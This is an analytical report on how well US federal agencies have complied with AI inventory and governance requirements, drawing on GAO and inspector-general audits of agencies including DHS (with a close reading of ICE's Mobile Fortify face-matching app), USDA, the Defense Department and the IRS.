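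| Requirement | Met | Partly met | Not met | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare an AI inventory | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Publish it | 18 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Name a responsible official | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan to bring AI into line with EO 13960 or retire it | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Plan for regulating AI in industry | 2 | 0 | 4 | 16 |

The sixth requirement was a plan to follow OMB's guidance, which agencies could not write until OMB issued it.

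Every agency produced a list and named an official, but agencies did much worse at planning what to do about systems that broke the rules. Of the eight agencies with no such plan, Commerce and Interior had concluded that their AI already complied. Four others said that work was planned or under way, more than a year after the August 2022 deadline. GSA was waiting for a new order and memo. NASA's plan contained no steps for dealing with AI that did not comply, so GAO gave it partial credit.

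Even a top grade on this row is only modest evidence of compliance, because GAO credits ten agencies with developing a plan but does not report whether any of them fixed or retired a system, which the order also required.

The grade for preparing an inventory is weaker still, because GAO graded only whether the file existed and assessed its quality in a separate part of the audit. GAO says this in a note under its table, but a reader who sees only the headline will miss it. Only three of the ten agencies with perfect grades had complete inventories: Justice, the National Science Foundation and the Social Security Administration. The inventories of Energy, Labor, State, Veterans Affairs (VA) and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had defects. The other two agencies, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Small Business Administration, had no inventories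 because they reported having no AI.

If agencies needed a complete inventory to pass, the pass rate among the 22 agencies would fall from 45 percent to 14 percent, or to 23 percent if HUD and the Small Business Administration still counted as passing.

There are reasons to doubt those two. The earlier study for the Administrative Conference had found AI at HUD, so Lawrence and colleagues counted HUD as compliant in their broad tallies, which accepted any posted statement, but as noncompliant among agencies with known AI. FedScoop reviewed the larger agencies' inventories and found that the Small Business Administration had left out apparent uses. HUD may have dropped its earlier project or never taken it past the planning stage, so the evidence does not show its statement was false. But when an agency reports having no AI, a reviewer has no document to read, and the agency's own statement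 exempts it from most of the requirements.

### Which agencies owed a plan

A more basic problem with the plans for regulating AI was that nobody outside the White House knew which agencies had to write one. EO 13859 required plans from "implementing agencies" with regulatory powers and left a White House committee to designate them. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the committee which agencies these were, got no answer, and settled on 41 likely candidates. Five of the 41, or 12 percent, had posted a plan by November 2022, a year and a half after the deadline.

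OSTP later told GAO that it had designated 14 civilian agencies. Three of the five plans came from those 14, so the rate is 21 percent. GAO narrowed the group to the six designated agencies that reported having authority over AI applications. It found plans at two of them, Health and Human Services and Justice, for a rate of 33 percent. GAO excluded the other 16 agencies because they reported having no such authority. One was the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), although it had posted a plan that Lawrence and colleagues thought fairly detailed.

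The plans varied widely in detail. The health department identified 11 statutes that let it regulate AI directly or indirectly, 12 priority uses and four planned regulatory actions. The Energy Department used the same template and wrote "None" in every section. The Stanford tally counts both as published plans. "None" could be correct, since Energy told GAO that it had no authority over AI applications, but readers can't tell from the completed template whether an agency looked and found nothing or didn't look.

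GAO gave OSTP partial credit for designating the implementing agencies and recommended that it send them a list. OSTP disagreed. Its lawyer argued that every agency with a seat on the committee was an implementing agency, that members knew they were members, and that the order did not require OSTP to notify anyone. GAO conceded the last point but replied that, under the order, the committee's chairs decide which agencies are implementing agencies based on the work they do, so an agency could not work out its own status. OSTP officials had also told GAO that they had not notified each agency and that there was no record of anyone else doing so. One agency told GAO it was "likely" covered, and two did not know whether they were.

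OSTP's argument is stronger on the wording, since the requirement was to designate agencies and GAO normally grades against the text. But agencies can't act on a designation they haven't heard about, and GAO was right to think that this mattered. Here it graded somewhat closer to the purpose of a requirement than it did in 2024, when it accepted a discussion at two meetings as full compliance.

### Reading the inventories row by row

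GAO compared the 20 inventories that agencies had sent to OMB with instructions from the Chief Information Officers Council, a group of the agencies' technology heads. For each AI use, agencies had to give its name, the office responsible, a contact, a summary of up to 200 words, the stage of development, and whether to withhold the entry from the public. The four options for the stage were: planned, or in production for less than six months, less than a year, or more than a year.

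Five inventories were complete, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. The complete ones were very short. Education listed one use, OPM three, Justice four, the Social Security Administration five and the National Science Foundation six. Together they listed 19 of the 1,241 uses in all the inventories, about 1.5 percent. NASA listed 390 uses and Commerce listed 285, and both inventories had several kinds of defect.

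GAO found these problems:

- Thirteen agencies left out required information. The stage was missing for 346 uses.
- Nine agencies made up their own stages, such as "exploratory", for another 151 uses.
- Nine agencies included a total of 277 research projects that the instructions excluded.
- Two inventories contained uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. The State Department removed 15 of its 71 entries for this reason, and the other inventory was Homeland Security's.
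- Four agencies listed some uses twice.

The first two defects together affected 40 percent of the entries, so readers could not tell from the stage column whether the government was running those systems or only planning them.

Blank cells can mislead in other ways. GAO treated a use as undisclosed if the agency had not answered the question about release, so it counted none of Energy's 117 uses as public. Energy later acknowledged that the release column needed completing, and Lawrence and colleagues had found an Energy inventory of 45 uses online, so at least some of the apparent secrecy was due to an incomplete form.

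Apart from missing fields, every defect on the list is something an agency included by mistake, because checking a spreadsheet can't reveal systems the agency left out. GAO's audit uses "comprehensive" to mean that each listed use had all its required fields. GAO did not test whether the inventory covered all of an agency's AI. The Stanford team gives one reason to worry that inventories omit systems. Energy's 45 public entries came from only three of its offices, and its fossil energy office, which was not one of the three, had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020. Some of those may have been research that the order exempted.

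VA's reply shows a different limit of checking a form against its instructions. The department had entered "FDA approved" as the stage of some medical AI, meaning that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared it. VA accepted GAO's recommendation but denied that its data had any gaps or inaccuracies. It argued that none of the four listed stages was true, so it could pick a false label, leave the field blank or write in the correct one. It also said that OMB had accepted the result. GAO answered that agencies had to choose from the list and could add an explanation in a comment column.

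GAO was right about the instructions, but VA's answer may have been more informative than a permitted one. A poor form can make it hard for an answer to be both complete and accurate. VA also objected that the council's guidance allowed certain research projects, and GAO agreed and withdrew that criticism. Auditors can misread instructions too, which is a good reason to let agencies comment on a draft.

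Other agencies blamed staff mistakes or differing interpretations. USAID said it had gathered its first inventory through emails and interviews and would switch to a single survey. NASA agreed only in part with the recommendation to correct its inventory, because it "relies on its AI practitioners to report faithfully" and some information might not exist. NASA's inventory therefore depends on several hundred self-reports, and a reviewer who finds every cell filled in can conclude only that staff answered every question.

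### Following the 35 recommendations

Of the 19 agencies that received recommendations, ten agreed with theirs, three agreed in part, four took no position, and OMB and OSTP each disagreed with one. Follow-up has been slow. GAO's page lists 31 recommendations as open and four as closed and implemented, the same number implemented as in July 2025.

| Subject of the recommendation | Number | Closed as implemented |
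|---|---|---|
| Correct the agency's AI inventory | 15 | 0 |
| Plan to bring AI into line with EO 13960 or retire it | 10 | 0 |
| Plan for regulating AI in industry | 4 | 1 |
| Duties of OMB, OPM and OSTP toward the whole government | 6 | 3 |

None of the 25 recommendations about agencies' own AI has closed. Four others have closed, based on three documents. An OPM memo from February 2024 closed two, because it both listed the programs that lend staff between offices and suggested how to expand them. The Transportation Department closed another by showing GAO that it had reviewed its authority over AI and sent OMB a plan in April 2024, almost three years after the deadline.

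The fourth closure is the oddest. EO 13960 required OMB to post a public schedule of the AI guidance it planned to write. OMB had not done so when GAO circulated its draft report in October 2023. Later that month President Biden signed EO 14110, which gave OMB a list of tasks with deadlines. OMB argued that this made a separate schedule unnecessary. GAO accepted the argument, changed the grade to "implemented" before publishing the report, and closed the recommendation in July 2024.

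GAO's decision to close the recommendation is defensible. The schedule was meant to inform agencies and the public about upcoming guidance, and EO 14110 did that. But OMB met the requirement without writing anything, almost three years after the original order, through a document with a different main purpose. President Trump rescinded EO 14110 in January 2025, which also ended the schedule, though the recommendation remains closed.

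The open recommendations are at very different stages. Leaving aside the three to Homeland Security, GAO's latest notes put them in these positions:

| Latest position | Number | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| GAO had received no update | 5 | Health and Human Services (2), Labor, OPM, OSTP |
| The agency described plans or work under way | 17 | Interior (3), Agriculture (2), Commerce (2), GSA (2), NASA (2), Treasury (2), Education, Energy, State, USAID |
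| The agency reported completion but supplied no document | 2 | EPA (2) |
| The agency supplied a document that fell short | 2 | Transportation, VA |
| GAO found the work partly done | 2 | OMB, OPM |

The newest of these notes dates from August 2024. Nearly all the completion dates that agencies gave have since passed, and agencies have had to compile new inventories under new instructions. "Open" therefore means only that GAO has not confirmed completion, and some of the work is probably done. OMB's entry is a likely example, since GAO kept it open in May 2024 because OMB had not given agencies a template for their plans. OMB had evidently produced one by 2025, when an appendix to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* used a copy of it.

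### Claims that arrive without a document

The two recommendations to EPA are the simplest example of an agency claiming compliance without documenting it. In November 2023, EPA wrote to GAO that it had made its inventory "fully compliant", but also promised that by the end of the year it would add any missing data to the version GAO had seen. In June 2024, EPA again reported that it had updated the inventory, and said it had put its new plan for governing AI into effect. It sent GAO neither the updated inventory nor documentation that the plan was in effect. The original inventory had only four entries, so sending the new one should have been easy.

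An agency that supplies no documentation may still have done the required work. In November 2023, OPM told GAO that it had estimated how many federal employees work on AI and forecast how many such employees agencies would need. It supplied no documentation, so GAO refused to count the work as done. By May 2024, GAO had confirmed both the estimate and the forecast. OPM's statement had probably been true when it was made, but GAO was right not to rely on it without evidence.

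The OPM forecast also shows that a required document can exist but be of little use. In the same letter, OPM called the forecast "extremely premature" because agencies had not yet worked out which jobs involved AI, and it expected the numbers to change dramatically. It produced them anyway because the law required them. GAO correctly gave credit for the forecast, but an agency planning its hiring would have had reason to ignore it.

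Two other agencies sent inventories, but GAO reviewed them and kept both agencies' recommendations open. In November 2023, VA asked GAO to close its recommendation, stating that its new inventory contained all the required information and had passed an internal quality check. When VA supplied that inventory in June 2024, GAO found required information missing. Transportation's recommendation stayed open because its inventory followed the previous year's instructions. If GAO had relied on agencies' reports of completion, it would have closed the recommendations to both VA and EPA.

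### Better filing rates in 2024

Agencies became much better at publishing required AI plans. After OMB issued M-24-10, they had until late September 2024 to publish the plan or "no AI" statement that the AI in Government Act requires. Stanford HAI found in October that 86 percent of large agencies (those under the Chief Financial Officers Act and independent agencies with at least 1,000 employees) had done so. The 2022 search for agencies' plans on regulating AI had found 12 percent of them.

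The two groups of agencies differ, so the figures are not a clean before-and-after comparison, but the later requirement avoided most of the problems of the earlier one. Agencies without AI had to say so in writing, so a missing filing was no longer ambiguous. OMB supplied a template, and each agency had a Chief AI Officer responsible for the result. Lawrence and colleagues had attributed the poor results of 2022 to both vague instructions and a shortage of staff and leadership. The jump suggests that clearer instructions can fix much of a filing problem fairly quickly.

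They did not show whether the plans were good. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, reviewed the plans against the memo's requirements, including the duty to stop using AI that did not comply. It published the results in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*.

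## Comparing an AI inventory with the systems it describes

An inventory can have an answer in every cell and still be wrong, so checking its accuracy means comparing it with the systems the agency actually uses. GAO and the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did some of this when they examined the department's inventory several times between 2023 and 2026. Errors in this inventory can matter a great deal. DHS includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Officers at both agencies use AI to help decide whom to stop or investigate.

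### Two incomplete inventories

DHS published its first inventory in 2022, listing 21 uses of AI. In December 2023, GAO reported that this inventory was one of 15 that were incomplete or inaccurate. It recommended that DHS add the missing information and follow the instructions, and DHS agreed. In March 2024, DHS submitted its 2023 inventory as proof that it had done so, but GAO found that "gaps remained" and left the recommendation open.

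GAO needed only the spreadsheet and the instructions for both checks. By then it had also completed a review that started from the systems instead.

### Whether a listed use was AI

In February 2024 GAO published a review of DHS's use of AI for cybersecurity, which described how DHS had compiled its 2022 AI inventory. The chief technology officer's staff asked the department's bureaus for their AI uses and received 79. They cut these to 21 by removing pure research projects and uses that a bureau had marked as sensitive, both of which EO 13960 exempts, along with others that did not meet the criteria. The staff compared the descriptions with the legal definition of AI and talked to experts in the bureaus, but they relied on the bureaus to decide whether a system was AI. Some bureaus did not reply when the staff asked for corrections.

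Two of the 21 uses concerned cybersecurity, and GAO planned to examine both. One, Automated Scoring and Feedback, attaches a confidence score to reports of cyber threats that DHS shares with companies and other governments. In July 2023, after several interviews and requests for documents, staff at the DHS agency that runs the tool told GAO they did not consider it AI. They also said they did not understand how to get it removed from the list, where it still appeared in November.

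A sample of two entries, one of them wrong, is too small to estimate an error rate for the whole list. It is also debatable whether that entry was wrong, because GAO relied on the tool's operators, and the chief technology officer's staff disagreed with them. The staff had listed the tool because, in their view, it met the definition in EO 13960, which is broad enough to include a system that handles unpredictable tasks without much human oversight. The operators presumably knew best how the tool worked, but the definition might still have covered it. GAO's criticism of the procedure was better supported, since DHS had published an entry that two of its own offices understood differently.

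GAO then used 11 practices from its own framework for responsible AI to assess the other tool, which flags personal information in threat reports so that an analyst can remove it. DHS had fully implemented four of the practices and partly implemented five. It had not implemented the other two, which were to document where the tool's development data came from and to assess whether the data were reliable. The inventory form at the time had no field for either, so a correctly completed entry would not have shown either problem.

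DHS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to verify the accuracy of what bureaus submit. GAO's page for the review lists all eight as open, with no confirmed action on any.

### Uses missing from the public list

Omitting a tool that identifies people is worse than wrongly listing a tool as AI, which does the public little harm. In November 2023, DHS belatedly added several facial comparison uses to its inventory, and Ben Winters of EPIC commented that inventories "are only as valuable as compliance with them is."

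The inspector general tested for omissions in audit OIG-25-10, published in February 2025. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the auditors found 66 AI uses on DHS's internal inventory that the department had left off the public one without formal justification. One was ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Just Security counted 67 uses on the public list for 2023. If the auditors used that list for their comparison, DHS was publishing only about half of the uses it knew about.

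Some of the 66 uses may not be violations, because agencies can lawfully withhold sensitive uses. Nextgov gives the harsher account, describing all 66 as omissions from mandatory reporting. EconoTimes' wording suggests a missing explanation, which is a smaller fault but still a serious one. If DHS does not record why it withheld a use, neither auditors nor its own managers can tell whether the use was lawfully exempt or left out by mistake.

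The audit also found that DHS had documented 13 AI uses at least a year late and had no standard process for verifying that its AI complied with federal rules, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) notes that the inspector general praised the department for appointing a chief AI officer and setting up working groups, but identified 20 areas that needed improvement.

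Comparing the internal and public lists was a better test than reading either one alone, but it could find only systems that DHS had already recorded. Contracts might reveal some of the others. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) pointed out that Palantir, a data analysis company long known as a DHS vendor, first appeared in the inventory for 2025. Its earlier absence may have an innocent explanation, such as products that contained no AI, and an auditor could check this against the contracts.

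Shortly before the inspector general's report came out, DHS published an inventory of 158 active AI uses, which it called its most comprehensive to date (DHS, 2024). Just Security considered the inventory a significant achievement that cleared up inconsistencies in the previous list, though it found important shortcomings. The number of listed uses had more than doubled in a year. Some of the increase probably came from better reporting and some from new AI, but the totals don't distinguish between the two.

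### The inventory that GAO accepted

DHS posted its 2025 AI inventory on January 28, 2026. FedScoop's figures add up to 205 active uses, 51 of which DHS classified as high-impact. DHS decided that another 46 were not high-impact, although OMB presumes that such uses are. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE find addresses.

In February, according to EconoTimes, GAO found that this inventory contained the required information. That presumably satisfies the December 2023 recommendation, which GAO's 2024 notes had left open. DHS needed more than two years and at least one failed attempt to reach this result. GAO did not establish whether individual systems worked or what effects they had.

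Some information in the January inventory was out of date or wrong. DHS revised the inventory that summer, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the two versions. In January, ICE listed a high-impact translation tool for immigration interviews as "pre-deployment". The revised entry listed it as deployed, with a start date of June 2025, about seven months before DHS posted the January version. "Pre-deployment" is a permitted answer, so a reviewer checking for required information would have had no reason to question it.

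DHS also deleted its entry for AskTSA, which sorted travelers' questions for airport security staff and had been in use since December 2024. The inventory has a label for retired systems, and DHS used it for four other systems. Because DHS removed the AskTSA entry without explanation, readers cannot tell whether the tool is still running.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the revised translation entry an example of good disclosure because it names the vendor, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them. He also complained that the tool had been operating for a year before it appeared in the public inventory. Both comments are fair. The revision made the record more accurate and exposed an error that GAO's check was not designed to find.

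### Reading one entry: Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE officers use to identify people in the field. An officer photographs a person's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the images to CBP, whose systems compare them with government records and return possible matches with biographical details. ICE lists the app as high-impact.

The table shows the January 2026 entry as it appears on *AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party website that displays DHS's data, with a rating for each answer on the five-level scale. Neither GAO nor DHS assigned these ratings.

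| Field | ICE's answer | Level of evidence | What would be stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Deployed since May 20, 2025 | Accurate record, because press reports support it | Usage logs |
| Authorization to operate | Yes, with two system names | Statement | The signed authorization |
| Training data | ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models | Statement, though against ICE's own interest | CBP's test results |
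| Testing before deployment | In progress | Statement | Results from photos taken in the field |
| Impact assessment and independent review | In progress | Statement | The signed assessment |
| Monitoring | Protocols in progress | Statement | Monitoring logs |
| Operator training | An answer about monitoring protocols | None | Attendance records and course material |
| Fail-safe and appeals | In progress | Statement | A demonstration; decided appeals |

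The published inventory is a document showing that DHS met its duty to publish, but its answers about safeguards are only ICE's statements. The evidence on the app's stage rates higher because there is a second source. A letter from EPIC (2025) and other groups cites a June 2025 report by the news site 404 Media, based on leaked emails, that ICE was already using the app.

The answer about operator training seems to be a mistake, because it repeats the answer in the monitoring field word for word, including a misspelling of "progress". The website may have introduced the error, but if it was in DHS's file, GAO accepted an inventory in which at least one required answer belonged to a different question.

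Even a true "yes" under authorization to operate would be little evidence that the app identifies people correctly, because a secure system can still return the wrong name.

The entry also lists "None" under demographic variables, which means only that the system does not use characteristics such as race or sex as data. A face-matching model can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others. EconoTimes notes that OMB's 2025 memo, unlike its 2024 memo, does not explicitly require agencies to look for such differences.

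Most of the safeguards were "in progress", which the form allows. This did not yet breach OMB's memo, because agencies had until April 3 to document the minimum practices. But ICE had been using the app for eight months, so it was too late to test it before deployment. The January entry showed the public that officers were using a high-impact app with no finished testing, impact assessment, fail-safe or appeal process. Readers could reasonably believe this, because agencies have little reason to invent such an admission.

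By the revision dated June 12 and posted in July, the answer on monitoring had changed to "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The lettered answers in the January version suggest that ICE was choosing from a menu, so this sentence is probably a standard option rather than the agency's own wording. EconoTimes found no monitoring results or performance rate in the entry.

The new answer looks better for ICE but is harder to rely on than the old one. A protocol is a plan for monitoring, and ICE could have a good one without ever applying it. The website's *Glossary* defines ongoing monitoring as evaluating a system's performance, accuracy, bias and compliance after deployment. The answer does not show whether anyone has done this, or who judged the protocols sufficient. An earlier advocacy analysis, Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department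 of Homeland Security*, found that DHS often certified its own compliance instead of using a third party.

It is also unclear whether ICE met OMB's deadline, because DHS posted its revised answers about three months after it. ICE may have finished the work on time and updated the public file late, or it may have kept using the app without the required safeguards. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, raised this question with FedScoop about the high-impact uses in general. Dated test reports would answer it. DHS has since loosened its own rules by letting its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive (Wilkinson, 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*).

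### Who tests the app, and how well it works

ICE explains that it did not test the models because CBP owns and operates them and the app only displays the results. ICE refers readers to CBP's entry for details of the models. Some division of labor makes sense, since two agencies need not repeat the same test of the same model, and Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* describes the app as one part of a much larger biometric system.

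But the accuracy of a match also depends on how officers use the app. They may photograph people who are moving, or take the photograph at night or from an angle. A test of the model on clear photographs would not show how often it fails under those conditions, and ICE is in a better position than CBP to measure this. Since OMB's memo allows testing without access to the code, ICE could photograph volunteers whose identities it knows and count the errors.

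Public evidence on the app's performance seems at first to conflict. The Japanese company NEC supplies the face-matching technology to CBP. According to Biometric Update's *ICE’s facial recognition app is new*, NEC's algorithms have consistently placed among the most accurate in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and British police have used its software for the same kind of identification since 2023. But WIRED, quoted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*, reviewed government records and reported that the app "is not designed to reliably identify people in the streets".

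Both accounts could be right, because a good algorithm can still lead to bad results when the photographs are poor or when officers treat a possible match as a definite one. WIRED also cites an estimate that ICE has used the app more than 100,000 times. If 1% of those uses produced a wrong match, there would be about 1,000 wrong matches. The inventory entry gives no error rate, and the real rate could be much lower or higher than 1%.

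The app's privacy review and its inventory entry have a similar weakness. DHS staff complete a short screening form to decide whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment. According to EPIC's letter, the form for Mobile Fortify indicated that one was required, but privacy officers at ICE and CBP decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient." One of the existing assessments concerned a database of enforcement records.

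The older assessments do not obviously cover an officer photographing someone on the street, though ICE could argue that they cover the records and matching systems behind the app. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* reports that, according to the form, the app collects faces, fingerprints and locations without notice or consent. It adds that under DHS policy the form is an initial screening step, and collecting such data should trigger a full assessment. A reviewer who asked only whether privacy documents existed would have received them, even though none was written specifically for this app.

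According to Biometric Update's account of OIG-25-10, the inspector general had found that the DHS privacy office did not effectively track which reviews were required, and that both it and the department's civil rights office lacked the resources for their oversight duties. Some of the gaps may therefore result from a shortage of staff rather than an intention to avoid scrutiny.

### What a public inventory is supposed to show

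In *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) contend that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. According to EconoTimes' summary, they also argue that the inventory gives readers too little information about any one system to judge how risky it is or what it does in practice. This second criticism would apply even if DHS had followed every instruction.

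One reply to the second complaint is that public inventories are meant to disclose agencies' uses of AI, as EO 13960 and the later statute require, not to prove that the systems are safe. A spreadsheet covering hundreds of systems is a poor place for a technical evaluation. Disclosure also helps critics. Much of the public criticism of Mobile Fortify's safeguards relies on answers that ICE itself published, and the January inventory was the first official confirmation that NEC supplied the technology. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* defended publication but criticized DHS for defining AI's impact on rights and safety too narrowly. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research organization, told FedScoop that the inventory is "a window in", but that it reflects what officials are willing or able to reveal.

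The reply is reasonable about test results, but it does not excuse the 66 unlisted uses or the translation tool's false status, because those are failures to disclose. It also does not account for the columns on testing, monitoring and appeals. OMB added these columns, so it evidently wanted the inventory to include some information about safeguards as well as uses.

Mobile Fortify only partly supports the claim that disclosure made the criticism possible. The public first learned of the app from leaked emails in June 2025. DHS published a revised inventory the next month but did not add the app until January 2026. The July file revised the 2024 inventory, so DHS may have thought that a tool launched in May 2025 belonged in the next one. Because OMB requires an inventory only once a year, an agency can follow the schedule and still use a new system for many months before listing it.

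DHS could also object that more detail would help people evade its officers. CBP made this argument about other AI models when it redacted documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the information would "educate adversaries on threats and techniques". This is a good reason to withhold some details, such as the exact score at which the system reports a match, but a much weaker one for withholding the date of the last test, the name of the office that ran it or the overall error rate, which would be little help to someone trying to avoid identification.

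## Testing whether safeguards operate

Even an accurate inventory shows only which safeguards an agency claims to have for its AI. To learn whether those safeguards operate, auditors can pick systems and ask for the records that a working safeguard produces, or run a system themselves and count its errors. In 2025 and 2026, auditors of federal AI mostly used records, contracts, surveys and interviews.

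Auditors who check every system on a list get the true rate for that list, and those who check a random sample can estimate it with a known margin of error. Most of these audits used a judgmental sample, in which auditors choose systems that look risky or that differ in useful ways. This is a good way to find problems, but a percentage from such a sample describes only the systems in it.

### Missing authorizations at the Agriculture Department

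The broadest test is *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, which the US Department of Agriculture's (USDA) office of inspector general published in May 2026. From July 2025 to March 2026, inspectors checked whether each of the 82 AI uses that USDA had listed as operational in its 2024 inventory had an authorization to operate, the formal security sign-off. A USDA regulation has required this authorization since 2014 for every IT system, including cloud and contractors' systems, and staff must keep the paperwork in a central database.

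The inspectors found that 73 of the 82 uses, or 89 percent, had started operating without an authorization and did not appear in the database. The other nine had authorizations, but two lacked required documents. Seven uses, or 9 percent, passed both checks.

The inspectors checked every listed use, so these figures have no sampling error, but the real share could still differ from 89 percent. USDA compiles its inventory by asking staff once a year to report their own AI, and the inspector general concluded that nobody could verify that the list was complete. Uses that the chief information officer's office doesn't know about are unlikely to have its authorization, so a full list would probably show a smaller share of authorized uses.

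However, the inspector general treated each approved use as a system. Some of the 73 may be features of software that an official had already authorized, such as a chatbot inside an office suite. USDA hinted at this in its reply, where it promised to review authorized systems for newly added AI and to do its own risk assessment only where there is none from another source, such as the FedRAMP program for cloud services. But USDA did not dispute the count, and adding AI to an authorized system can create risks that the original reviewer never considered.

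A missing authorization means that no senior official has formally accepted the risk of running the system. The system may still be secure, and even if it isn't, its output may be correct.

The inspectors also picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact and asked how USDA had classified them. They found that the chief information officer's office "had not performed or documented its reviews as required." This wording does not show whether anyone had assessed the uses informally. Either way, USDA could not reliably apply the minimum practices because it had no dependable record of which systems needed them.

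The inspector general then compared USDA's work with seven requirements of M-25-21, OMB's 2025 memo on agencies' use of AI:

| Requirement | Deadline | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a Chief AI Officer | June 2, 2025 | Yes |
| Develop a compliance plan | September 30, 2025 | Yes |
| Publish an AI strategy | September 30, 2025 | Yes |
| Publish an AI inventory | Yearly | Yes |
| Update agency policies to cover AI | December 29, 2025 | No |
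| Develop a generative AI policy | December 29, 2025 | No |
| Apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI | April 3, 2026 | No |

All four requirements that USDA met produce something the public can see, while the three it missed concern internal rules and working systems. USDA's inspector general marked its published plan for complying with M-25-21 as compliant, but the officials responsible told inspectors that they had not updated or developed any AI policies or procedures.

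The last "No" in the table is based on fieldwork that the inspectors finished in March, just before the deadline for the minimum practices. They discussed the results with officials on April 23, and USDA does not seem to have caught up by then, since it agreed with the finding and set September 30 as the date for a department-wide rule on impact assessments.

USDA accepted all four of the inspector general's recommendations. It planned to use a checklist by June 30 to identify AI in every IT purchase. By the end of the year, it planned to revise its policies and have a process for reviewing authorizations when AI is added. To close the recommendations, the chief information officer's office must send evidence, mostly copies of these documents, to USDA's own chief financial officer. The inspector general asked for no further response. USDA could probably meet these terms without authorizing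 any of the 73 uses, so an inspection that looked for operating safeguards may end with only documents as evidence.

### Responsible AI at the Defense Department

The Defense Department has its own rules for AI. It adopted ethical principles in 2020, grouped its plans for applying them under six "Responsible AI" tenets in 2021, and listed 64 lines of effort in 2022. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance, while the military services and defense agencies, which the department calls components, carry out much of the work. GAO reported on this work in October 2026, after a two-year audit.

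CDAO's records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as unfinished in April 2026, so by its own count the department had finished 55 percent in about four years. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first to be finished was naming or hiring a Responsible AI lead in each component, and appointments had also come quickly under the early orders.

The department's main forum for sharing this work is the Responsible AI Working Council, which dates from 2021. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes GAO's findings at length, reports that CDAO officials acknowledged the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. For example, Air Force officials designing their own oversight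 had trouble learning what other components did.

The council existed throughout this period, so an auditor who asked only whether the department had one would have recorded full compliance. Asking members when they last met and what they had missed was a much better test than looking for a meeting invitation, which GAO accepted in 2024 as evidence for the Chief AI Officers' council.

A 2023 memo authorized ten posts, including an AI ethicist, for the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that the office had filled three of them by February 2026.

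GAO also surveyed ten components between June and August 2025, partly during the council's lapse, and asked each about one AI use. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

- Four respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment. Seven said that someone would.
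- Six said that their office had identified operational risks, and four said that it had not.
- Nine components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps toward oversight activities.

Nobody had to produce a log to support these answers, so the unfavorable ones, like ICE's admissions about Mobile Fortify, are more believable than the seven promises of monitoring. Some components explained what stood in their way. A Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent said that contractors' proprietary models came with too little information about their data or algorithms.

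Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that, according to officials, weapons and other projects do not always adhere closely to the guidelines. This fairly describes the ten cases GAO examined, but GAO warned that they cannot show how common the problem is. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026 and thought the real number was higher. Even if GAO had chosen the ten cases at random, finding the problem in four of them would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

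GAO recommended that CDAO write a charter for the council that sets out roles and how often it meets, and that CDAO address the staff shortage. The department agreed by email. A charter may be enough to close the first recommendation if GAO follows its past practice. GAO earlier accepted guidance that "describes a process" for reviewing the department's AI strategy each year as meeting the intent of a recommendation. A charter would help auditors by giving them a meeting schedule to check against, but members could still skip meetings when they have other priorities.

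The standard has also changed. The department's January 2026 strategy ties Responsible AI to models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications. A future auditor might therefore mark a project down for keeping a restriction that an earlier auditor would have seen as a safeguard.

### Lost staff and missing test records at the tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) listed ten AI uses in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, 77 of which were still in development. It uses AI to answer taxpayers' questions, detect fraud and help choose whom to audit. In a report published in March 2026 after nearly two years of work, GAO checked the IRS inventory for blank fields and inconsistent dates, searched other documents for uses missing from the inventory, and interviewed officials. GAO could also see 65 uses, just over half of the total, that the IRS did not have to publish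 because they were sensitive or were research.

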